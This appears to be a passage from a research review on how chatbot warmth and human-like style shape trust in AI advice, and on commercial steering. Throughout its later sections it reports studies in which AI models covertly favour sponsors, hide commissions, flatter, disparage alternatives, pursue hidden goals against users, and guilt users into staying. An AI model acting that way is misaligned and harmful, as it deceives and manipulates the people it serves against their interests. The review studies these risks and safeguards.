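The plain assistant shifted confidence the most. Warmth alone reduced the shift by 7.7 points (p = .022) and background references alone reduced it by 7.6 (p = .025), after adjusting for participants' personalities and experience with AI. The assistant with both did not differ significantly from the plain one. Yazan and colleagues offer several explanations, none of which they tested. Praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, emojis may have made the assistant seem less competent, and analogies that added no information about the budget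 may have diluted the arguments.

Most participants who had approved the budget rejected it after talking to an assistant, at nearly the same rate whether its tone was warm (57.0 percent) or neutral (57.1 percent). Only 11 of the 116 who had first rejected the budget switched to approving it, as the experts did. Total approvals fell from 291 to 136.

The participants who deferred to the assistant did not make a mistake, because neither side was right. The researchers invented both the experts' assessment and the counterarguments, and wrote them as opinions without factual claims. A participant who changed sides may have weighed the arguments well.

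Some participants may not have deferred to the assistant. It spoke last and answered questions, while the experts had only a written assessment and no chance to reply. A second group of experts making the same arguments might have changed just as many minds. Average confidence in the experts also ended at 60 out of 100, so many participants probably rejected the budget while still thinking fairly well of the experts who proposed it. The decision was also hypothetical, so no one in Harborview would actually be flooded.

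### How small an effect the experiment could detect

Yazan and colleagues calculated that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of warmth or background references on confidence if its standardised size was at least 0.20, or about 9.5 points on the 100-point scale. For the interaction between the two cues, the threshold was 0.24, or about 13 points. The effects they found were all smaller than these thresholds. Effects that small can be detected with some luck, but those that are detected tend to look larger than they are. The ranking of the four assistants is therefore less secure than the p-values suggest, and a repeat with new participants could well change it.

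The 80 percent chance of detecting an effect applies only to confidence. For decisions, a rough calculation from the published counts shows that warmth would have had to change the switch fraction by about 16 percentage points for the same chance of detection. The results make a difference of more than about 12 points in either direction unlikely. But the experiment could not have reliably detected a difference of five points, which would matter to a company whose assistant advises millions of people.

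### False health claims in a conversational style

For *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared list and received a false answer, written in a more or a less conversational style. Participants trusted the more conversational assistant more, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The study's abstract doesn't give the size of the effect, so it may be small.

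The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. As McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes them, the four arrangements were:

- no means of checking
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a verification button that people had to click before they could go on
- the same kind of button, which they could click or ignore

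The warning icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half clicked it when doing so was optional. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, so the optional button probably looks more effective than it is. Requiring everyone to click avoids this problem.

Every answer in the experiment was false, so we don't know whether the buttons made people better at telling true from false or just made them distrust every answer. To find out, a study would also have to let people check some correct answers.

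It is also unclear why the conversational style worked. In their journal abstract, Liao and Sundar attribute its effect to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgments. In an earlier conference abstract on an experiment with the same design and number of participants, they attributed it to social presence. Both could be involved, since an assistant that feels like a social being will also seem less mechanical.

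### Why both results can hold

The two experiments varied different things. All four Harborview assistants answered people's questions in conversation, and participants rated even the neutral ones 4.49 out of 7 for warmth, so the researchers were adding praise and emojis to something that already seemed fairly friendly. Liao and Sundar instead varied how conversational the assistant was. Most of the effect may come from getting a reply that fits one's own question, leaving emojis little to add. Hildebrand and Bergner's comparison of a web form with a chatbot also suggests this, as does a study by Anderl and colleagues, in which conversational presentation made information more credible than static text and its errors harder to spot.

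The two studies also measured different outcomes. Liao and Sundar asked participants how credible the information was, while the Harborview participants made a decision. Someone can find the claim about ginger a little more believable and still go to chemotherapy. Similarly, in the Harborview study, the assistant's manner affected confidence in the experts but had no detectable effect on the vote. A shift of a few points in confidence will change a yes-or-no decision only for people who were already close to switching.

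These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them together in one experiment. The topics also differed greatly, as with a false claim about cancer and an opinion about a budget.

### Wrong answers that people could look up

Added warmth can affect decisions too. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions and showed them a chatbot's answer to each. Three of the answers were wrong. The chatbot wrote neutrally to about half the participants. For the rest, it opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. Everyone could search the web or ask another chatbot, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

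When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than the neutral one (p = .030). Based on the published estimates, a typical participant had about a 35 percent chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot and about a 53 percent chance with the warm one. Accuracy on these questions was not detectably lower with the warm chatbot. These results are compatible because each question had three wrong options, and people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer often chose another wrong one.

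The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large for right answers (0.66) as for wrong ones (0.72). The researchers emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was significant, but the effect on right answers narrowly missed significance (p = .057). The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more inclined to agree whatever the chatbot said.

Access to other sources did not solve the problem. Eighty-two participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, so checking was mostly a personal habit. People were no more likely to check when the answer was wrong. Visiting websites was not linked to higher accuracy, partly because the researchers had chosen questions on which web sources conflict and had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from misleading search results. People who tended to consult other AI tools, however, were more accurate. Liao and Sundar's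 button was easier to use, since it let people see whether evidence supported the answer without searching for it.

Yazan and colleagues suspect that warmth matters most when people are unsure. A bachelor's thesis, *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), offers slight support. In its experiment, 108 people judged four moral dilemmas before and after hearing a chatbot's advice. A caring tone did not make people give the advice more weight overall, but it seemed to do so for those with little confidence in their first judgment. This result was exploratory, and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, so the study is weak evidence either way about the effect of warmth.

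People who are unsure may follow a machine's advice whether or not it acts human. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments in which participants made simulated life-or-death decisions from ambiguous images. The robots introduced themselves as fallible and then gave random advice, but participants often reversed their decisions when a robot disagreed. Human-like social behaviour increased trust only modestly, and this effect was largely independent of whether the robot looked human.

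A less friendly manner may even help people reject errors. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with community health workers in India. In clear-cut cases, the workers accepted more than half of the wrong advice overall. With a chatbot that wrote in the formal style of a health department, they accepted only 9.1 percent of wrong advice and still trusted 90.5 percent of the correct advice. This result is unusual because a manner that is the same in every answer shouldn't reveal which answers are wrong. Perhaps the official tone prompted workers to check the advice against their training. The figures may also rest on very few cases, since one acceptance out of 11 would give 9.1 percent.

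### After a visible mistake

In the studies discussed so far, most users had no clear sign that the assistant was wrong. When users do notice a mistake, a human-like personality could make them more forgiving, as people are with each other, or more disappointed.

In three experiments by De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), reported in *Almost Human*, participants received advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust fell less when the agent was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain. These differences largely disappeared when the agents tried to repair trust as a person might. A plain assistant that handles its mistakes well may therefore keep as much trust as a human-like one.

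*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, a replication, found little evidence of this resilience in any of the agents it tested. Sixty people guessed the meaning of 96 foreign words with help from a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer. The share of correct advice fell from 100 percent to zero, and trust declined differently across the four.

Resilient trust isn't necessarily good for the user. If an assistant's advice is getting worse, a personality that slows the loss of trust keeps people following that advice for longer than they should.

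By contrast, angry customers can react more harshly to a chatbot when it is human-like. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the higher expectations that human-like chatbots create. The effect disappeared when the chatbot solved the problem or when people expected less of it from the start. Customers who were not angry slightly preferred the human-like version, according to the American Marketing Association's summary of the paper.

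Four of the team's five studies were experiments. The other used 461,689 chatbot sessions from a telecommunications company whose customers all used the same human-like chatbot. The researchers counted how often customers used its name, as a sign that they were treating it as human. Among angry customers, those who used the name more were less satisfied. This result is open to doubt because people also repeat a name when they are exasperated, and customers rated only about 7.5 percent of the sessions. The experiments are better evidence. In one comparison, people rated the company behind the chatbot 4.12 out of 7 when it was a standard bot and 3.52 when it introduced itself as Jamie (Hadi, 2019, *Humanizing Chatbots*).

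These findings conflict less than they appear to, because De Visser and colleagues studied trust in an adviser whose answers slowly got worse, while Crolic and colleagues studied satisfaction with a service that left an angry person's problem unsolved. A user who loses money on David's recommendation might react either way, depending partly on how much David seemed to promise.

Most tests with generative AI have looked at what the assistant does after it makes a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people talked to Drew, a sociable chatbot that used GPT-4o for small talk. Drew asked about their day, said it liked Italian food, and later made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, either Drew, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrected people's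 beliefs about equally well but left different impressions of Drew, as these ratings out of 7 show.

| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences are medium-sized, at about 0.6 standard deviations. Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction avoided damaging Drew's credibility. However, participants rated Drew only at the end, so the experiment can't show whether self-correction preserved their trust, restored it or raised it above its original level.

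People who felt a stronger connection with Drew changed their beliefs more, but only when Drew made the correction. A friendly personality could therefore help an assistant undo its own errors, provided the assistant detects them. The researchers arranged for this in advance, but a real model may never detect its error, or may "correct" a true statement because the user objects to it.

Every participant met the same sociable Drew, so the experiment doesn't show whether a plainer chatbot would have lost more trust. *Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* compares the two more directly. After an AI doctor failed, people's trust recovered somewhat more if the doctor was human-like (an average of 4.03 versus 3.72). The difference was statistically significant but accounted for only 1.6 percent of the variation. Accepting the blame and offering emotional support each had a slightly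 smaller effect.

### Who is more susceptible

Some evidence suggests that knowledge of the subject protects people against wrong advice. Among the Indian health workers, those with more experience and education seemed less likely to follow wrong advice, although the study reports this only as a descriptive pattern. In the investment experiment, perceived human-likeness was less closely tied to trust among people who rated their financial knowledge highly.

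In the quiz, however, people who said they were familiar with a question's topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answer (p = .008). One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants, which were the subject of a later, more famous study. Somebody who vaguely remembered the elephants would have felt familiar with the topic and found the wrong answer convincing.

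The evidence on AI literacy conflicts. The Amsterdam and Leiden team asked people in both of its experiments how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "token". In the Harborview experiment, people who knew more of the terms trusted the assistant's honesty less but were more likely to reject the budget after talking to it (p = .008). In the quiz, those who knew more terms gave more correct answers when the chatbot was wrong (p = .012).

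The difference may arise because the quiz had correct answers and Harborview did not. People who understood how chatbots fail could use that knowledge in the quiz, whereas following the assistant in Harborview was not a failure of judgment. In the quiz, literacy had no detectable link to agreeing with the chatbot's wrong answers or to checking them. Literacy may have helped people choose among the remaining options more than it made them suspicious.

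Self-reported AI literacy may also partly reflect confidence, since a person can recognise the word "token" without knowing when a chatbot is likely to be wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite research by Tully and colleagues that tested AI knowledge objectively and found that people who knew less were more receptive to AI.

General trust in chatbots was a clearer predictor in the quiz. People who trusted chatbots more agreed more often with both right and wrong answers, and visited fewer outside sources. The researchers treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the quiz, but they measured it afterward, so the quiz may have influenced it. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers, but also more of its right ones.

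Agreeable participants in the Harborview experiment reported more trust in the assistant but were less likely to follow its advice (p = .032). Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants stayed loyal to the experts, who had spoken first. The result could also be due to chance, since the experiment tested five traits.

Much less is known about age. The quiz participants were aged 19 to 78, and older people knew slightly fewer of the AI terms (a correlation of −0.20). But neither experiment included age in its main statistical models, so neither shows whether a warm manner influences older people more than younger people.

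## Using personality to steer users for someone else's benefit

Suppose a user asks a shopping assistant to recommend a coffee machine, and the company behind the assistant earns a commission on every sale. The assistant compliments the user's taste, then recommends the machine with the highest commission. An honest assistant could be just as friendly, but its recommendation would serve the user's interests rather than the company's.

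### What counts as manipulation

*Persuasion* is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats *manipulation* as a harmful kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion, which is open about its goals and offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine. A salesperson who earns a commission can still persuade rationally.

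Researchers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation as covert influence in pursuit of a hidden objective, often by exploiting a person's biases and emotional weaknesses. Akbulut and colleagues adopt a different account, in which manipulation deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting information.

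The table applies both accounts to four versions of the shopping assistant.

| What the assistant does | Manipulation as hidden influence | Manipulation as bypassing reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| States the commission, gives accurate reasons | No | No |
| Hides the commission, gives accurate reasons | Yes | Only if it leaves out reasons that matter |
| States the commission, relies on praise | No | Yes, if the praise does the persuading |
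| Hides the commission, relies on praise | Yes | Yes |

The first version is honest salesmanship. The assistant in the example is the last version, which is wrong on both accounts. The accounts differ on the two versions in between, and each has a weakness there. Human salespeople rarely disclose their commission either, but customers assume there is one. Sabour and colleagues argue that people are sceptical of advertisers for this reason but mostly see an AI assistant's recommendations as unbiased, so an assistant that doesn't disclose a commission hides more than a salesperson would.

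The second account seems to fit personality better, because a warm manner is never hidden. The user can see the praise, though not its purpose. But praise is also ordinary politeness, and it is hard to say when it has bypassed someone's reasoning. One rough test is whether the recommendation would still convince the user without the praise.

The word "deliberately" is also a problem. If a company rewards a model for sales, the model may learn to flatter customers without anybody having planned it. It still seems reasonable to hold the company responsible, at least once it knows about the flattery.

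### When steering harms the user

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish harm in the process from harm in the outcome. Manipulating someone, for example into buying a coffee machine, disrespects their ability to decide for themselves, even if the machine is excellent. The outcome is harmful only if the manipulation works and the result is against the person's interests.

A commercial assistant is most likely to lead to a bad outcome when the company's interests conflict with the user's, the user can't judge the advice, and the assistant's personality discourages checking. Suppose 100 people ask for a coffee machine, and the assistant recommends the one with the highest commission, which is a poor choice for 50 of them. Of those 50, 40 can't tell this from the assistant's description. If half of the 40 read an independent review and change their minds, the other 20 buy the unsuitable machine.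 If a friendlier manner reduces the share who check from a half to a quarter, 30 people buy it. If the company earned the same from every machine, it would have no reason to push the unsuitable one, and the friendly manner would do much less damage.

The evidence that personality discourages checking is thin. In the quiz experiment by Yazan and colleagues, whether people looked things up depended mostly on personal habit. Many people don't check much anyway. Rahman and colleagues cite a survey of Americans who had followed financial advice from generative AI. One in five had acted on it immediately, without asking a follow-up question, and nearly a third said the advice had hurt their finances.

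### Whether models will favour a sponsor

A company doesn't need to train a special model to create such an assistant. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models a system prompt for a flight-booking service. The prompt suggested that the model prioritise airlines that paid the company a commission. The model then had to recommend either a sponsored flight or an equivalent one at nearly half the price.

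Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 percent for GPT-5.1 and 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well-off (64.1 percent) than to those who seemed poor (48.6 percent). In other tests, the models seldom lied about a flight, but some highly praised the sponsored option or left out its price when it compared unfavourably. GPT-5.1 failed to mention the sponsorship 89 percent of the time.

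The researchers did not vary the assistants' personalities, so these results are about selection and wording. They also did not test human users, and newer models may behave differently. The behaviour seems fairly easy to disrupt. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated part of the study and added a short instruction from the user. The most effective instruction cut the rate of sponsored recommendations to about a forty-seventh of its previous level in ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. But users have to suspect a problem before they think of adding such an instruction.

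### Steering readers towards a novel

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people follow this kind of steering. In January 2024, 528 people in the United Kingdom had ten minutes to chat with ReadMentorAI, a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. It discussed two Haruki Murakami novels, *Norwegian Wood* and *Kafka on the Shore*, and participants then said which they would buy.

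The system prompt told the assistant to promote one of the novels subtly, by emphasising its strengths and gently pointing out the other's weaknesses. It also told the assistant to be accurate and to keep its preference secret. The prompt was the same for both groups, except that the titles were switched.

People were about 36 percentage points more likely to choose a given novel when the assistant promoted that novel rather than the other one. So across both groups, about 68 percent chose the promoted novel, compared with the 50 percent expected if the assistant had no influence.

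Despite the paper's title, most participants detected the steering. About 61 percent said that the assistant had tried to influence them, and nearly all of these named the right novel. The steering worked both on those who noticed it and on those who didn't, perhaps a little better on the second group (p = .09). The instructions had told everyone that the assistant represented a seller who preferred to sell some books more than others, so the influence was only partly hidden, and participants may have been more suspicious than ordinary shoppers.

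The assistant had the same conversational tone in both groups, so the experiment can't show what its personality contributed. It did mention a novel nearly twice as often when promoting it as when promoting the other one. In one published conversation, it also used praise much as the coffee-machine assistant does. The user liked fantasy and crime novels, which suited *Kafka on the Shore* better, but the assistant was promoting the realistic *Norwegian Wood*. When the user mentioned being open to new things, it replied, "Given your adventurous spirit, you might find 'Norwegian Wood' particularly compelling." An assistant that adapts its pitch this way can present almost any taste as a reason to buy the promoted product.

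The choice was hypothetical, and both novels are well regarded, so nobody lost much by following the assistant.

### Sponsored books in a larger shop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a more realistic experiment that separated the effect of the conversation from that of the persuasion. The researchers asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book they expected to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 in January and February 2026. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others chatted with one of five leading models.

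The detection score in the table is the share of the books a participant identified as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
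| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

If people had chosen at random, about 20 percent would have picked a sponsored book. Neither putting sponsored books first nor replacing the search page with a chat made much difference. Telling the model to persuade people produced the large increase, which was similar for all five models. The labels did not significantly reduce sales, though the results don't rule out a reduction of up to about 12 percentage points.

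Salvi and colleagues did not vary the models' personality, but they did examine how the models argued. The models described sponsored books at greater length and in warmer language, and gave the other books flat descriptions or added warnings about them. Disparaging the alternatives was the strongest predictor of people's choices, followed by tying the sponsored book to the reader's own tastes. The models chose these tactics themselves, so the links may not be causal. Still, a user watching for excessive enthusiasm could easily miss that the alternatives were described flatly.

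It is less clear that the steering harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for one dollar, and those whom the model had persuaded were about as likely to keep it as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of conviction. A simpler explanation is that the sponsored book was usually a reasonable choice, because each search in the chat returned the five closest matches to the reader's request, one of them sponsored. The experiment therefore shows that a model can redirect people among similar products, but it might have less success with a plainly worse one. After learning of the sponsorship, about 5 percent of the persuaded participants gave up their book for the dollar, compared with about 1 percent of those who had used the search page.

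An earlier experiment also found that people tend to miss advertising in a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), 179 people used a chatbot with no advertisements, with unlabelled advertisements in its replies, or with similar advertisements and a disclosure. About half of those shown the disclosure still noticed no advertisements. Participants rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies without any, but called the practice manipulative once they learned about it. The chatbot inserted products that suited the topic and the user's interests, and its personality again stayed the same.

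### Hidden goals in financial and emotional decisions

None of the book experiments offered a harmful choice, but Sabour and colleagues included harmful options in hypothetical decisions. Each of their 233 participants considered three problems, all about either purchases (a fitness tracker, weight-loss medication and a clothes shop) or emotional difficulties (low self-esteem, a conflict with a friend and criticism at work). Each problem had one good solution and three harmful ones. For the fitness tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that was over budget, and one that was cheap to buy but needed a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant built on GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

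One assistant had instructions to serve the user's interests. A second had a hidden goal, with 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of established psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips. The table shows how often participants changed their preference.

| Change in preference | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
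|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful purchases (35.8 percent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 percent for the one with a hidden goal), but the gap is large either way.

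The list of tactics made no detectable difference to these decisions. Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden goal is enough without the list. That is roughly right, but the second assistant was also told to reason about the user's beliefs, emotions and vulnerabilities before replying, so it may already have been using some of the same tactics. All three assistants also had the participant's Big Five scores, and the study did not compare different personalities.

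The assistant with the list mostly chose pleasant tactics. It tried to make the user feel good in 29.8 percent of its replies about purchases and 45.8 percent of its replies about emotional problems, and it rarely used guilt, so it behaved more like the flattering shopping assistant than a bully. Most participants found all three assistants helpful. In the purchase problems, though, 28.9 percent of those who used the assistant with the list mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent for the other manipulative assistant and none for the neutral one. The extra tactics may have made the steering easier to notice without making it more effective.

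Akbulut and colleagues also found that a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, but how often it used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. Counting the compliments in a shopping assistant's replies would therefore not show how much it influenced its users. The researchers ran nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, finance and health. In some versions, they told the model to use manipulative tactics. In others, they gave it only a hidden goal and told it not to deceive anyone. These experiments varied the model's instructions about persuasion rather than its personality.

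### Companions that make it hard to leave

An AI companion's personality can itself be used to pressure users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers had a language model play the user, exchange a few messages with the companion and then say it was leaving. They collected 1,200 replies, 200 from each platform, and identified six manipulative tactics. Some companions implied that they would be hurt if the user left. Others pressed the user with questions or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

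A companion can hardly make someone feel guilty for leaving unless it seems to have feelings, so this tactic depends partly on its human-like character. But since a model played the user, these conversations can't show whether real people would have stayed. The company also probably gains time spent in the app rather than a purchase. Ferrario and colleagues point out that a company's wish to keep users engaged can encourage human-like design, while users and institutions bear the harm.

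### What companies have done by late 2026

OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the advertising business reached annualised revenue of $1 billion in under 200 days. By October 21, over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and the advertisements were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. OpenAI presents ChatGPT to advertisers as a place where people compare options and decide what to buy.

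*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system in which a specialised language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and the system runs an auction and displays a sponsored placement. One format, shown in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), has product pictures with a "Learn more" button. This format is closer to the neutral placements in the book experiment, which had little effect, than to the persuasive chat. High revenue doesn't prove that the advertisements strongly influence users. Days before OpenAI announced its revenue milestone, advertising agencies were complaining that they saw no results from the advertisements, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026).

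Companies have also released personal agents that can act for the user. Meta launched Muse on September 8 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked*, 2026), and OpenAI followed with Dots three weeks later. Both can access a user's emails, logins and calendar (Parvez, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, 2026). Dots can also make purchases through accounts the user connects, and on December 2 OpenAI made them available on a cheaper subscription (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026).

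OpenAI gave Dots an obvious personality by making them colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). A Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions, which gives the user a chance to stop a bad purchase. How much this helps depends on whether people read the request, and they may read less carefully when it comes from a cute character they have named. That is a guess, since none of these experiments tested it.

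Critics fear that companies will combine advertising with a trusted assistant and steer people covertly. Sabour and colleagues worry about advertisements that exploit a user's personality, and Salvi and colleagues worry about the same methods in politics, health and finance. In the experiments, researchers instructed the models to steer people. This shows that current technology can do it, but not that OpenAI or Meta instructs its assistants to do so. Users would find it hard to detect, because a sentence in a hidden system prompt was enough to sway most of the models Wu and colleagues tested.

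Purchasing agents could make steering harder to spot, because a user who sees only the final choice can't notice that the agent criticized the alternatives. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) examines how an agent might steer users through the questions it asks. An agent designed to sell an expensive coffee machine, for example, could ask whether the user likes cappuccino but not what their budget is. The study is a simulation without human participants, so it shows that this kind of steering is possible but not how often it would work on people.

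### Whether human-like design also helps people use good advice

Defenders of human-like design reply that it also helps people benefit from good advice. Ferrario and colleagues list claimed advantages, including easier access for people who find formal interfaces intimidating and help with understanding difficult material. They also describe a meta-analysis by Klein (2025), in which human-like cues in text chatbots had a small positive effect on users' responses, including trust and behaviour. OpenAI makes a related case for advertising, which it says helps pay for free access to ChatGPT.

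This would be true only if a human-like manner made people follow more good advice without also making them follow more bad advice. There was little sign of that in the quiz experiment, where the estimated effect of warmth was about the same for right and wrong answers. The book experiment tested a related claim, that a conversation helps people choose. People who chatted were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it.

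The best evidence that a reassuring assistant can also help users comes from Sabour and colleagues' neutral assistant, which had instructions to offer reassurance and serve the user's interests. With emotional problems, people moved to the best option more than twice as often as to a harmful one. With purchases, they moved to a harmful option almost as often as to the best one, so the assistant was not much help on balance. The study had no version without reassurance, so the good results may have come from the content of the advice rather than the reassurance.

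A friendly personality may help people who would otherwise get no advice. Someone too embarrassed to ask a bank about debt might ask a friendly chatbot, and sound advice could save them a good deal of money. But the same personality will also attract people to a chatbot that earns a commission on loans. In one of the tests by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored service likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, 71 percent of the time.

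## Design safeguards and legal rules

Developers should stop a chatbot from recommending predatory loans, whatever its personality. They can also change how the chatbot behaves so that people are less ready to accept bad advice. The chatbot can write less like a person, express doubt, disclose who pays for its recommendations, or encourage users to open its sources. Researchers have tested each of these safeguards, but often by asking people what they thought of the chatbot rather than observing what those people did.

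### Removing human-like language

If "happy to help" makes people trust an answer more without improving it, deleting the phrase should let them judge the answer by its content. *Dehumanizing Machines* (Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) collects 28 such edits from earlier papers and from 350 Americans who rewrote chatbot replies to make them less human-like. People removed "I", sympathy, compliments and follow-up questions. At least one reader found something human-like in about 80 percent of the 700 replies.

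Some of these edits would make an adviser worse. Participants cut direct advice such as "you need to", as well as information the user had not requested, because it suggested a thought process. If someone wants to put all their savings into their employer's shares, an unrequested warning may be the most useful part of the reply. Participants also corrected mistakes, which they saw as human. This improves the reply, but people tend to expect machines not to make mistakes, so a stiff, error-free style could also lead them to trust the advice too much.

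Of the 11 earlier papers that proposed changes to a system's output, only five tested whether the changes made the system seem less human. There is even less evidence on how such changes affect people's decisions, and it conflicts. In the quiz experiment described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong answers from a neutral chatbot than from a warm one. In the flood-budget experiment, however, the plainest assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most.

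Developers can also train a model to sound less human overall. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, first needed a way to measure human-like tone. They used GPT-2, an older language model, to estimate how probable a text *s* is after "He said" or "She said", and how probable it is after "It said":

score = log [P(*s* after "he/she said") / P(*s* after "it said")]

If GPT-2 assigns "Hello!" four times the probability after the human pronouns, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. A line of computer code would probably score below zero. The researchers then trained a model to produce lower-scoring replies, which made it sound less human without reducing its performance.

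Users may not mind if assistants sound less human. In more than 400,000 comparisons of replies, people tended to prefer the less human-like one. Some told the researchers that pleasantries made replies longer and less informative. This is compatible with the evidence that people like flattery, because a reply can flatter in an impersonal tone, as in "The decision was commendable," which has no "I" or emoji. A developer who removes human-like wording therefore still has to check for sycophancy separately.

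### Expressing uncertainty

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can state invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. An assistant that expressed doubt when it was likely to be wrong would give users a reason to check. Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of guidance for designers, suggests phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". The page draws on an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024), in which 404 Americans answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions.

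Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine that was right half the time. For some, half of the answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…"), and for others, half began with impersonal doubt ("It's unclear, but…"). The table gives the estimated averages. For participants who didn't see the AI's answers, the first column shows how often their own answers matched the AI's.

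| What participants saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answers | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI, first-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and improved their accuracy, while the changes with impersonal doubt were too small to be reliable. However, the two versions did not differ significantly on either measure, so these results don't establish first-person wording as the better safeguard, despite its reputation. Impersonal doubt also clearly reduced agreement with the answers that contained it. People agreed with 70.9 percent of those answers, compared with 84.7 percent of the same system's confident ones.

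The researchers chose at random which answers would express doubt, so the doubt was no guide to which answers were wrong. It improved accuracy partly because the AI was wrong so often. Impersonal doubt raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time, the average change would be:

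0.1 × 15.2 − 0.9 × 11.7 = −9.0 points

The same calculation for first-person doubt gives a loss of about 2 points. An adviser that is usually right therefore has to express doubt selectively, so its personality prompt should not call for "might" and "could" in every answer.

Expressing doubt in the first person also conflicts with the advice to remove "I". The conflict hardly mattered in this experiment, because people did not find the AI more human when it wrote "I'm not sure". But they were less willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to avoid the phrase.

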